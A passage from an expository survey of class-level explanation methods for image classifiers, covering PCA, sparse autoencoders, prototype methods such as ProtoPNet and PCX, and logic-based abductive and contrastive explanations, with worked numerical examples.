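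PCA gives the same result every time on the same data, but a small change in the data can change the result a lot. In the worked example, the eigenvalues, which measure the variation along each eigenvector, are 50 and 12.5. If they were equal, any two perpendicular directions would do equally well, and a few extra photographs could turn a component for feeders into a mixture of feeders and flowers.

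### Split and mixed properties

An autoencoder may also divide one property among several features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching feature of an ordinary autoencoder explained about 53% of the variation in a shape, while methods that group several directions into a block explained 93% to 97%. Splitting a property can make its coverage look lower than it is. For example, if 90% of hummingbird photographs show a beak, but one feature responds to left-pointing beaks and another to right-pointing ones, each feature might have a coverage of only 45%.

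The opposite problem is a component that mixes several properties. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) examined eight features of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. One feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, but sometimes to the engine area instead. Calling it "landing gear" would overstate how common landing gear is among the images that activate it. In the study of Barlow, four of the 14 practitioners couldn't describe one of the two groups of images they saw, in some cases because a unit responded to two things at once, such as sky and wires.

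Sharma also tested whether the network needs these features. Blurring the region where a feature was most active, along with its surroundings, changed the label in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. But setting the feature to zero throughout the image never changed the label. The region matters, but the network seems to represent the evidence in it with several features at once, so removing them one at a time could make each look unimportant, much like painting out only the feeder in the either-one model.

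### Features that disappear into the class mean

Class-wise PCA has a more basic limitation for finding what the members of a class share, because it subtracts the class average before looking for components. If every photograph in the worked example had a beak that added 2 to the first unit, the average would rise from (5, 3) to (7, 3), but the differences from the average would stay the same, and so would the eigenvectors and components. The beak would raise every score by 2, but only through the constant term. PCA is therefore poorly suited to finding a feature that all the photographs have, though it is well suited to finding one that varies between them, such as the feeder in 15% of them.

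Sharma avoids this by subtracting the average over all the aircraft instead, which removes only what the different families have in common. One of the resulting features responds to the struts between the wings of biplanes, and 49 of the 50 image patches that activated it most came from a single family, the DH-82. PCA on that family alone might have missed the struts, because almost every member has them.

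The lost information is also easy to recover, since it is still in ψ̄. *Salient ImageNet* ranks units by their entries in this average, except that it groups images by assigned rather than true label, which doesn't change the top five units. Its ranking therefore complements PCA. Comparing the averages with those of a contrast set would make the ranking more informative. Suppose the two units in the worked example contribute 5 and 3 on average for hummingbirds, but 4.5 and −1 for other photographs. The first unit has the higher average for hummingbirds, but the second accounts for 4 of the 4.5 points between the average score for hummingbirds and the average for other photographs.

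## Explaining a class by prototypes

A class average may not resemble any member of the class. Prototypes avoid this problem by letting one example stand for many, but researchers use the word for different things. In MMD-critic, a method for summarising datasets, a prototype is a whole example, such as a photograph of a hummingbird in flight. In ProtoPNet, an image classifier, it is part of an example, such as the hummingbird's beak. In PCX, which explains existing classifiers, it is a list of how much each concept typically contributes to the class score in one group of images.

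A photograph of a hummingbird in flight shows wings, sky and a long beak, but not which of these features other members of the class share. A prototype that is a part of an image or a pattern of reasoning leaves fewer possibilities, though some ambiguity remains.

### Typical whole examples

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, choose prototypes that are distributed as much like the whole dataset as possible. We can apply their method, MMD-critic, to a single class. It needs a measure of similarity between any two examples, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. It then tries to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

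MMD² = (average similarity between two class members) − 2 × (average similarity between a class member and a prototype) + (average similarity between two prototypes)

The averages include each example paired with itself. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many members, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. At each step, the method adds the prototype that lowers MMD² most.

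Suppose 80 of 100 hummingbird photographs show a bird in flight and 20 show a bird at a feeder. For simplicity, let the similarity between two photographs be 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Two in flight | 0.68 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.08 |
| One in flight, one at a feeder | 0.68 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Three in flight | 0.68 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.08 |
| Two in flight, one at a feeder | 0.68 − 1.2 + 0.556 = 0.036 |

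The best choice of two prototypes leaves out the feeder, because including it in one of them would overstate its 20% share. The feeder first appears in the third prototype.

MMD-critic therefore also selects criticisms, which are members that the prototypes represent badly. For each example x, it computes

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the class members) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

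When both prototypes show birds in flight, f is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for a photograph at a feeder and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for a photograph of a bird in flight. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent examples like x, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. The method picks examples where f is far from zero in either direction, with an extra term that favours variety. Its picks can therefore include both neglected and over-represented examples, which the sign of f distinguishes.

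Criticisms are useful for finding rare subgroups, where spurious features may go unnoticed. For two breeds of dog in ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In a pilot study, people assigned images to the right group 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, and 75% with prototypes alone, but the study had only three or four participants, according to slides about the paper by Jitkrittum (2017).

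A later method, *SPOT*, also learns how important each prototype is. It searches for a small set of weighted examples whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset. The distance between the two distributions depends on how much weight must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. In the example, one photograph of a bird in flight with a weight of 0.8 and one of a bird at a feeder with a weight of 0.2 would match the class exactly. Each weight would then equal the share of the class made up of that kind of photograph.

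Neither method needs a classifier. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo compared handwritten digits by their raw pixels and photographs of dogs by a network's hidden activations. Even the hidden activations of two photographs can be similar because of properties that don't affect the class score. These prototypes show which kinds of example are common in a class, but not which features the model uses or which distinguish the class from others.

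### Typical parts

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, makes comparison with prototypes part of the classification itself. Lee and colleagues count it among concept-based methods, because it represents each prototype as a vector in a hidden layer. The network classifies an image as follows:

1. Its convolutional layers turn the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each with its own list of activations.
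2. It measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it to a similarity, ln[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest similarity that each prototype reaches anywhere in the image.
4. For each class, it multiplies these similarities by the class's weights and adds up the results.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2. The similarity falls to 4.6 when d² is 0.01 and to 0.7 when d² is 1, so only close matches contribute much. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototype of that species' head with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.4.

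Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes. During training, a cluster cost falls when every image has a patch close to at least one prototype of its own class, and a separation cost falls when images stay far from the prototypes of other classes. Training then replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of its class, so that people can look at it. The last step pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero, which makes the model rely less on reasoning such as "this is not a sparrow, so it is a woodpecker".

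The separation cost encourages prototypes to be distinctive, and the cluster cost encourages the ten prototypes together to cover the class. One prototype could match every member of the class, or each of the ten could match a different tenth, so the cluster cost doesn't prove that the whole class shares any given prototype.

Chen and colleagues looked up the patches closest to some of the prototypes. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. When a prototype's closest patches came from several classes, the patches usually showed background, and Chen and colleagues could remove the prototype automatically. This would probably remove hummingbird prototypes that show sky. One that shows a feeder would be more likely to be kept, because few photographs of other birds contain a feeder.

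Across six base networks, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate at classifying birds than the same network without prototypes, and with two of them it was more accurate. But like a concept bottleneck model, ProtoPNet is a new classifier, so its prototypes can't explain a model already trained another way.

The later versions *ProtoPShare*, *ProtoPool* and *PIP-Net* let classes share prototypes. According to *ProtoMask* (2025), a shared prototype can represent a more general feature but can also be more complex. *ProtoMask* keeps separate prototypes for each class to make them easier to interpret. Other versions compare directions in the hidden layer instead of distances. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this change is the main reason for the high accuracy of the best recent models.

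Soria and colleagues also address the problem that the best matches alone may not guarantee the label. Suppose an explanation lists the two highest similarities, 6 and 5, both for hummingbird prototypes with a weight of 1. The other similarities can be at most 5. But if all ten jay prototypes had a similarity of 5, jay would score 50, above the 11 points that the explanation shows for hummingbird. The method therefore adds prototypes to the explanation until no other class could win. It can also use the distances between prototypes to rule out impossible cases, since a patch very close to a beak prototype can't also be close to a distant wheel prototype.

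### Typical patterns of reasoning

PCX works with existing classifiers. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, treat each neuron in a hidden layer as a concept and find a class's prototypes as follows:

1. Pass the training images of the class through the network.
2. For each image, use layer-wise relevance propagation to compute how much each concept contributed to the class score.
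3. Divide these relevances by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a list ν for each image.
4. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the lists:

p(ν) = λ₁ N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each Gaussian N describes a group of images. Its mean μ is the prototype and gives the group's typical relevances, Σ describes how the relevances vary, and λ is roughly the group's share of the class. A mean may not correspond to any real image, so PCX displays the training images closest to it.

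PCX compares a new prediction with a prototype by subtracting the prototype's list, μ, from the prediction's list, ν. The difference shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, water was more relevant than in the prototype and redness was less relevant.

The method also measures how unusual the whole combination is. The probability of ν under one Gaussian depends on

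(ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)

which is large when the relevances differ from the prototype by more than they normally vary. Suppose the hummingbird class has two groups, with average relevances of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) for plumage and feeder. Within each group, both relevances vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new photograph has relevances of (0.35, 0.5). It is one and two standard deviations away from the second prototype, so the formula gives 1² + 2² = 5. For the first prototype it gives 9² + 8² = 145. The photograph clearly belongs to the second group, although the feeder matters slightly less than usual.

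Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances make better prototypes than activations. For each group of eight similar ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat, they computed one prototype per class and used the prototypes to classify new images. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. They called this test "coverage", although it measures accuracy rather than the share of a class with a feature. The table shows the range of accuracies over three networks. The activation figures use the highest activation of each neuron in the image.

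| Test | Relevances | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| New images assigned to the right class | 56–71% | 28–40% |
| Telling members from images of other, similar classes (AUC) | 0.71–0.83 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Similarity of prototypes computed from different parts of the data | 0.91–0.96 | 0.99 |

Relevances were much better than activations at separating similar classes, presumably because they leave out activations with little effect on the class score, but they were slightly less stable. When Dreyer and colleagues removed a prototype's highest-ranked concepts, the class score fell only a little more for relevances than for activations, so the evidence that relevances better capture what the model uses is weaker.

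PCX can also detect images that don't belong to any known class. For networks trained on birds, it distinguished bird photographs from unrelated images with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three established methods. For networks trained on ImageNet or the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, one of those methods did slightly better than PCX on average.

### Wrong labels and shortcuts in ImageNet

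Dreyer and colleagues looked at several prototypes per class and found groups of training images that nobody had intended to include, as well as features that occur with a class but don't define it.

| Class | Images or features that the prototypes revealed | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | Tigers | Wrong label |
| Passenger car (a railway carriage) | Buses and road cars | Wrong label |
| Lacewing (an insect) | Leopard Lacewing butterflies | Wrong label |
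| Carton | Cats sitting in cartons, and a Chinese watermark | Shortcut |
| White wolf | Fences | Shortcut |
| Windsor tie | Blur | Poor image quality |
| Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | Uniforms, in pictures with the head cropped out | Cropping during training |

The wrong labels probably came from searching for images by class name. The blur also explained why a network later mislabelled a blurred image from another dataset as "Windsor tie". The evidence for these shortcuts is relevance scores and inspection of the images. Removing the cat or the fence from a photograph would better test whether the network relies on it.

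PCX's results depend on the number of prototypes. The cats in cartons first appeared as a cluster of unusual predictions, and got their own prototype only when Dreyer and colleagues used more prototypes. With one prototype, the class "fireboat" appeared as boats spraying water, while additional prototypes separated spraying boats from those that were not spraying. But more prototypes made the results less stable, and estimates of how concepts vary together become unreliable when there are few images.

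A prototype is still an average within its group. An average relevance of 0.2 for the feeder could mean 0.2 in every image, or 0.4 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The variance is 0 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. A concept is most clearly common to a group if its mean relevance is high and its variance is low.

### Choosing features that define a class

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, choose features by how much they reveal about the class, then use training images to illustrate them. COMiX is a classifier built on a B-cos network, a design in which the whole calculation for any one image reduces to a single matrix multiplication. This makes it possible to trace each feature's value exactly to the pixels. COMiX then takes these steps:

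1. Find the training image whose features are closest overall, and use its label as a provisional label.
2. Select the features with the highest mutual information with that class.
3. For each of these features, find the training images with the closest values of that feature alone.
4. Assign the most common label among the images found.

For a yes-or-no feature h and a class c, the mutual information is

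I(h, c) = Σ p(h, c) log [ p(h, c) / (p(h) p(c)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of having or lacking the feature and being in or outside the class. With logarithms to base 2, the mutual information for the photographs in the hummingbird table is 0.27 bits for a long beak, 0.09 for a feeder and 0.006 for sky. This ranking reflects both coverage and distinctiveness, and seems the most sensible order for a description of the class. However, mutual information doesn't show whether a feature is associated with being in the class or outside it, so a feature that nearly all other photographs have and hummingbirds lack would also score high.

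For one photograph of a Bombay cat, the closest images were seven Bombay cats and a boxer dog, which shows that one feature can match across quite different classes. COMiX was 74.3% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos network alone. The gap was larger for birds (74.1% against 79.2%), but COMiX lost no accuracy on cars.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested the pixel attributions by adding pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the model became confident. COMiX scored 0.74, while the best of six other methods scored 0.49. The reverse test removes pixels, and lower scores are better. COMiX did slightly worse than the others on this test, scoring 0.121 against a best score of 0.110. The other methods' scores came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is approximate.

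The selected features also don't account for the whole decision. COMiX uses all the features to assign a provisional label, then uses that label to select features, so a feature missing from the explanation could still affect the outcome.

### Similar to a network and similar to a person

An example, like a heatmap, doesn't show which properties matter. A bird's head might match a prototype because of its colour, its outline or its texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype that a ProtoPNet has learned. In principle, changing only the colour of the head and measuring the similarity again would show whether colour matters.

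The property that matters may also be one that people can't see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that two patches can be close in a hidden layer without looking alike to a person, or the reverse. They ran two experiments on photographs of birds, training three ProtoPNets with different base networks for each experiment.

In the first, they started from a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed some of the pixels by at most 8/255 of the full range, too little for a person to notice, to make the prototype match somewhere else. The head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and the network still predicted the right species.

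In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. Patches from compressed test images matched the prototypes well. When they used the uncompressed versions, the similarities dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost identical to people.

The first experiment requires someone to tamper with the image, and ordinary networks have the same weakness. The second is more worrying because the same problem could arise by accident if images of different classes come from different sources. The artefacts are a spurious feature shared by every training image of the class, and the model uses them, so a class-level explanation ought to report them. But a person looking at the prototype would see a wing and probably conclude that the class shares a type of wing.

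Hoffmann and colleagues found that adding altered images to the training data made the networks more robust but less accurate. They present their results as a reason for caution rather than a case against prototypes.

### Making sure that the evidence comes from the part

A related problem affects vision transformers, because they exchange information between all patches of an image. The activations at the position of a beak can then contain information about the feeder next to it, so a match with a beak prototype may partly depend on the feeder.

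Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much part-based transformers depend on the rest of the image when they process a part. They passed each part through the network alone and combined the results as usual. Because the networks had not been trained on isolated parts, Tomczyk and colleagues also retrained the last layers on them. The table shows accuracy on 200 bird species. The ProtoPNet in this test used a transformer instead of its original convolutional layers.

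| Model | Whole image | Isolated parts | Isolated parts, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, so its parts contain enough information to identify most birds. The other three models remained far below their original results. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues covered a part with a uniform colour. The four models still attributed 66% to 84% as much evidence to the covered part as before, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

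IsoPartFormer divides an object into up to six parts and processes each one separately, so a part's contribution to the classification can't depend on pixels outside it. The model compares every part, and every pair of parts, with learned prototypes for each class, and adds up the similarities. It was 91.9% accurate on the birds, compared with 92.6% for a version that exchanged information between all the parts. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the stated and actual effects, compared with 0.34 for the best of the other models.

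This largely answers the objection that a part's evidence may come from elsewhere, but a separate beak could still match because of its colour, its shape or compression artefacts. IsoPartFormer also crops each image to the object before classifying it, which prevents the model from relying on most background features. Its prototypes therefore can't show whether another classifier relies on a background feature such as a feeder.

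### Measuring how widely a prototype applies

A prototype on its own only illustrates what members of a class may share. It can help us find the features they do share if we identify the property it represents, count how many members have that property, and check whether the model uses it.

To measure the coverage and distinctiveness of a ProtoPNet prototype, we choose a minimum similarity and count the images that reach it in the class set and in the contrast set. The prototype's weight shows how strongly a match raises the class score. But if the network matched a compression artefact and we labelled it a feeder, these figures would describe the artefact, so someone still has to edit the feeder in the images to check the label.

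With PCX, we can also compare the prototypes of a class. A concept with high relevance and low variance in all of them is probably common to the class, while a concept relevant in only one belongs to a subgroup. Among the eight prototypes for "white wolf", one stood out for the high relevance of fences. From the share of training images in that prototype's group, we could roughly estimate how often the model uses a fence as evidence for a wolf.

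## Minimal sets of features that fix a label

A prototype shows features that often occur in a class, but a classifier may respond only to certain combinations of them. In the both-needed model, for example, neither the bird nor the feeder alone produces the label "hummingbird". The field of formal explainability uses logic to find the smallest sets of features that guarantee a classifier's label and the smallest sets that can alter the label when changed. Its methods check each set against every possible input.

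### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, defines both kinds of set for an input v that gets the label c:

- A set X of features is an abductive explanation if every input that agrees with v on X also gets the label c, and no smaller part of X is enough.
- A set Y of features is a contrastive explanation if some input that differs from v only in Y gets another label, and no smaller part of Y is enough.

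Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use a classifier with four yes-or-no features that makes a good example. It assigns the positive label if

(f₁ and f₂) or (f₃ and f₄)

For an input that has all four features, the abductive explanations are {f₁, f₂} and {f₃, f₄}, because either pair guarantees the label. Removing any one feature leaves the other pair complete, so the label stays the same. Changing the label requires removing one feature from each pair, so the contrastive explanations are {f₁, f₃}, {f₁, f₄}, {f₂, f₃} and {f₂, f₄}.

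We can find one abductive explanation by starting with all the features and going through them one by one, dropping each feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the label. The order determines which explanation we get. If we try to drop f₁ first, we get {f₃, f₄}, and if we try f₄ first, we get {f₁, f₂}.

This procedure is useful even for models that people consider easy to read. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one path tests five squares. If the top right and bottom right squares both contain an X, the prediction is already fixed, so an explanation that listed all five squares would include three that make no difference.

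### Computing one kind of set from the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Every abductive explanation is a hitting set for the contrastive explanations of the same input. If it shared no features with one of them, we could get a different label by changing only the features in that contrastive explanation. The features in the abductive explanation would stay the same, which would contradict its guarantee that they fix the label.

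The full, stronger result is that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the example, {f₁, f₂} shares a member with each of the four contrastive sets, but neither f₁ nor f₂ does so alone. A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one.

Search programs can find abductive and contrastive explanations together. They compute a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far and test whether fixing the features in that set guarantees the label. If it does, the set is an abductive explanation. If it doesn't, changing some of the other features can alter the label, so those features contain a new contrastive explanation.

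### From one input to a class

In the four-feature example, seven of the 16 possible inputs are positive, and they have no feature in common. Each feature occurs in five of them, a coverage of 71%, and also in three of the nine negative inputs. The pairs {f₁, f₂} and {f₃, f₄} each occur in four positive inputs, one of which has both pairs. Together, the pairs cover all seven positive inputs and no negative ones.

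Marques-Silva extends the definition to a class by dropping the starting input. A global abductive explanation of a label c is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values gets the label c. We get exactly these global explanations by collecting the abductive explanations of every input labeled c, with that input's feature values attached. Together they list the alternatives needed to describe a class with no common feature. XReason+ also pools the results for single inputs, but it would record only that all four features matter.

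Contrastive explanations don't extend as directly to a class, because a change that flips the label of one input may not flip the label of another. Their counterpart for a class is a minimal set of feature values that rules the class out, which Marques-Silva calls a counterexample. The positive class has four counterexamples, each with one feature absent from each pair. For instance, an input that lacks both f₁ and f₃ always gets the negative label.

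In another of Marques-Silva's examples, a set of rules classifies animals, described by their gills, teeth, beak and length, as dolphins or not. The label "not a dolphin" has two global explanations: the animal has gills, or it has few teeth and a length of 4. The beak doesn't appear in any explanation, however common it is among dolphins, because the rules don't use it.

### Checking only a sample of inputs

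With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. Software for logical reasoning can often avoid checking them one by one, but it requires access to the classifier's internals. Cooper and Amgoud propose checking only a sample of inputs, which also works when the internals are hidden. Testing a set of features then takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features, which is 50,000 for 1,000 inputs with 50 features.

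The price is that a set can look sufficient because the sample lacks an exception. Cooper and Amgoud show this with six inputs to the four-feature classifier:

| f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |

An input with only f₁ would be negative, but the sample has no input with f₁ and without f₂. Both sampled inputs with f₁ are positive, so f₁ alone appears to guarantee the label. The other pair, {f₃, f₄}, is identified correctly.

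Sample-based explanations of different classes can also contradict each other. A sample with mice and eagles might suggest that animals that feed milk to their young are mammals and animals that lay eggs are not, but a platypus does both. Exact explanations can't conflict in this way, because no possible input can satisfy the explanations of two different labels.

But checking every conceivable input means checking many combinations of features that can't occur. If we exclude these, some explanations may hold only because features depend on each other. For example, if every photograph with a feeder also shows a hummingbird, a feeder guarantees the label "hummingbird" even though the bird model ignores feeders.

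Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing which possible inputs they apply to. Here, the explanation "bird" applies to every photograph that "feeder" applies to, and to others, so they keep only "bird". In one of their examples, the label equals one feature, which is on exactly when enough of the others are. With 21 features, the ordinary definition gives 184,757 explanations of one input, and theirs gives one. However, the comparison doesn't help if two features always occur together. If every photograph of a bird also had a feeder, the two explanations would apply to the same photographs, and choosing between them would be arbitrary.

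### Features that must be absent

The counterexamples of a class describe it by what its members can't lack, or can't have. The neural ideal is an algebraic way to write such a description. Carina Curto and colleagues introduced it in 2013 to study which groups of neurons in a brain fire together, but it works for any collection of patterns of zeros and ones. It consists of polynomials that equal zero on every pattern in the collection, and its canonical form lists the shortest products of this kind. For the positive inputs of the four-feature classifier, these are

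(1 − f₁)(1 − f₃), (1 − f₁)(1 − f₄), (1 − f₂)(1 − f₃), (1 − f₂)(1 − f₄)

The first product equals 1 only if f₁ and f₃ are both absent, which never happens in a positive input. The four products are the four counterexamples written in another notation.

We could treat each neuron in a hidden layer as on or off and compute the same list from the images of a class. The product n₁(1 − n₂) on that list would mean that, in this class, neuron 2 is on whenever neuron 1 is. The problem with samples is severe here because twenty neurons have 1,048,576 possible patterns, and 100 images can show at most 100 of them. Many combinations would be on the list only because the sample happened not to include them.

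A Tsetlin machine, a classifier that Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, learns patterns called clauses, each of which lists features that must be present or absent. For every feature and its negation, a small automaton controls whether the clause includes it, and rewards and penalties during training change what is included. Some clauses vote for a class and others vote against it, and the machine assigns the class with the highest total.

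An absent feature usually describes a class poorly on its own, because most other inputs lack it too. Suppose none of the 100 hummingbirds in the invented collection has long legs. Of the other 900 photographs, 40 show an animal with long legs, such as a heron, and all 40 also show a long beak. "No long legs" then has a coverage of 100% but a distinctiveness of only 1.05, compared with 18 for "long beak". The clause "long beak and no long legs" still covers 90% of the hummingbirds and applies to only five of the other photographs, so its distinctiveness is 162.

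A clause isn't an abductive explanation, because other clauses can outvote it. If one clause votes for "hummingbird" and two vote against, the total is −1, and another class may win. To determine whether a clause guarantees the label, we would have to check all the votes that could occur with it.

### Formulas for neural networks

The abductive explanations described so far keep each feature at its exact value, which is restrictive for measurements. Suppose a network assigns a high risk of heart attack when

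age + cholesterol/5 > 100

A patient aged 60 with a cholesterol level of 250 scores 110. Neither value alone guarantees the label, so the abductive explanation contains both, and it applies only to patients with exactly these values. A range for each feature would include more patients, but it wouldn't show that a higher age can make up for lower cholesterol.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* defines a space explanation as any formula that guarantees the label for every input that satisfies it, so the inequality above would qualify. The method first uses a solver to prove that a given input can't get another label. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts a more general formula from the proof that still rules out every other label. The table compares the method's average results with those of two others, for a small network that predicts heart attacks from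 13 features.

| Type of explanation | Features that can vary | Inequalities and equations | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Range for each feature | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation was the fastest and least restrictive, but it produced an average of 51 inequalities, which few people could read. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the average to 6.4 but raised the time to about eight seconds. For a network with one hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits, most versions of the method produced 209 inequalities per image, and simplifying them for 50 images exceeded the two-hour limit.

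Deep networks are difficult because a typical hidden neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, and the solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Fifty neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by fixing some neurons in the state they have for the starting input. These states are added to the explanation as conditions, which keeps the guarantee valid but can make the explanation apply to fewer inputs.

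Kolárik and colleagues decide which neurons to leave free by making a small change to the input that gives it a different label. The neurons that this change switches on or off are probably important for the boundary between the classes, so the method doesn't fix them. The researchers can also suggest a state for each neuron to the solver without requiring it. With these changes, they explained deep networks that earlier logical methods could not handle. But they acknowledge that the formulas are still large and complex, and need further processing before people can interpret them.

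A formula of this kind can in principle describe a whole class, but both methods start from single inputs, so describing a class would take many formulas. For images, each formula would be about pixels.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace pixels with concepts and give up the exact guarantee. They study groups of images with the same true label and the same assigned label, such as cars that a network labels "car" or lakes that it labels "pasture". This keeps correct predictions and mistakes apart. Their method works as follows:

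1. Choose a vocabulary of 150 to 300 common words, and use CLIP to turn each word into a concept vector.
2. Translate an image's hidden activations into CLIP's space with a linear map.
3. Erase some of the concepts, translate the result back, and let the last layer of the original network classify it.
4. Find minimal sets of concepts that keep the label when all the others are erased (abductive), or that change it when they are erased themselves (contrastive).
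5. Test the sets found for one image on the other images in the group, and count how many images each set applies to.

The middle translation is unnecessary when the classifier is CLIP itself. Each set also records whether each of its concepts is positive or negative in the image. For example, "flight" is negative for a car if the activations point away from the vector for flight. A set applies to another image only if its concepts have the same signs in that image.

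Canizales and colleagues search for sets in three ways. The first tries every set of one or two concepts, and the second uses hitting sets. The third takes each set that the hitting-set search found for one image and tests it on the other images in the group. If part of the set is enough to fix another image's label, this method keeps only that part.

#### How to erase a concept

Erasing a concept should not affect the others, which is hard because concept vectors overlap. Suppose a layer's two activations are (3, 4) and the vectors for two concepts are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the activations by each vector entry by entry and adding the results gives the concepts scores of 3 and 5. Removing the first concept's direction leaves (0, 4), which lowers the second concept's score from 5 to 3.2.

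Canizales and colleagues' own method, orthogonal erasure, finds the closest activations that have a score of zero for the erased concepts and the original score for the others:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

Here z is the original list of activations, C has the concept vectors as its columns, t lists the desired scores, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC, which replaces the ordinary inverse when the vectors aren't independent. In the example, r is (0, 6.25). The second activation has to rise from 4 to 6.25 to keep the second concept's score at 5, so erasure can produce activations that no real image would.

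They compare this with two existing methods. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and deletes the terms for the concepts being erased. LEACE uses labelled examples to change the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

### Generalisability and maximum coverage

One image can have hundreds or thousands of minimal sets. For lakes labelled "pasture", one combination of methods found more than 10,000 abductive sets per image on average. Canizales and colleagues therefore measure whether a short list can describe the group.

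Their first measure, generalisability, divides the images into two halves at random and takes the K sets that apply to the most images in each half:

Generalisability@K = number of sets on both lists ÷ number of sets on at least one list

If two lists of five share four sets, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. The measure is strict, because two long sets that differ by a single concept count as different. For K from 1 to 5, the lists agreed in most of the groups studied. Chance would produce far less agreement, because there are thousands of possible sets.

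Maximum coverage@K is the largest number of images that any K sets can explain between them. Picking the K sets with the highest individual coverage may not reach this maximum. Suppose set A explains images 1 to 6, B explains images 1 to 5, and C explains images 7 to 10. A and B together explain six images, while A and C explain all ten. Finding the best combination takes too long in general, so Canizales and colleagues add whichever set explains the most new images at each step. Their figures could therefore slightly understate the true maximum.

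In each of the four groups the researchers discuss in detail, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer sets to explain every image, and the next-best methods needed ten or fewer. Across all the groups, ten or fewer sets were enough in most cases. Most sets applied to only a few images, and a few applied to nearly all. When the researchers pooled images from different groups, the coverage of individual sets dropped, which suggests that the sets are at least partly specific to their group.

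Sets of one or two concepts had higher coverage than longer ones. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for long sets is unnecessary. This pattern may come partly from how they count, because each additional concept adds a sign that has to match.

Full coverage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the study includes an image only if erasing the entire vocabulary changes its label under each erasure method used for that network. The labels of the excluded images must depend on something that the vocabulary doesn't describe, so these are the images for which an analyst would most need a new concept. Some groups were also tiny. The reported coverages for deer that a network labelled "car" are all multiples of 20%, so that group probably had only five images.

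### Does restoring a concept ever change the label?

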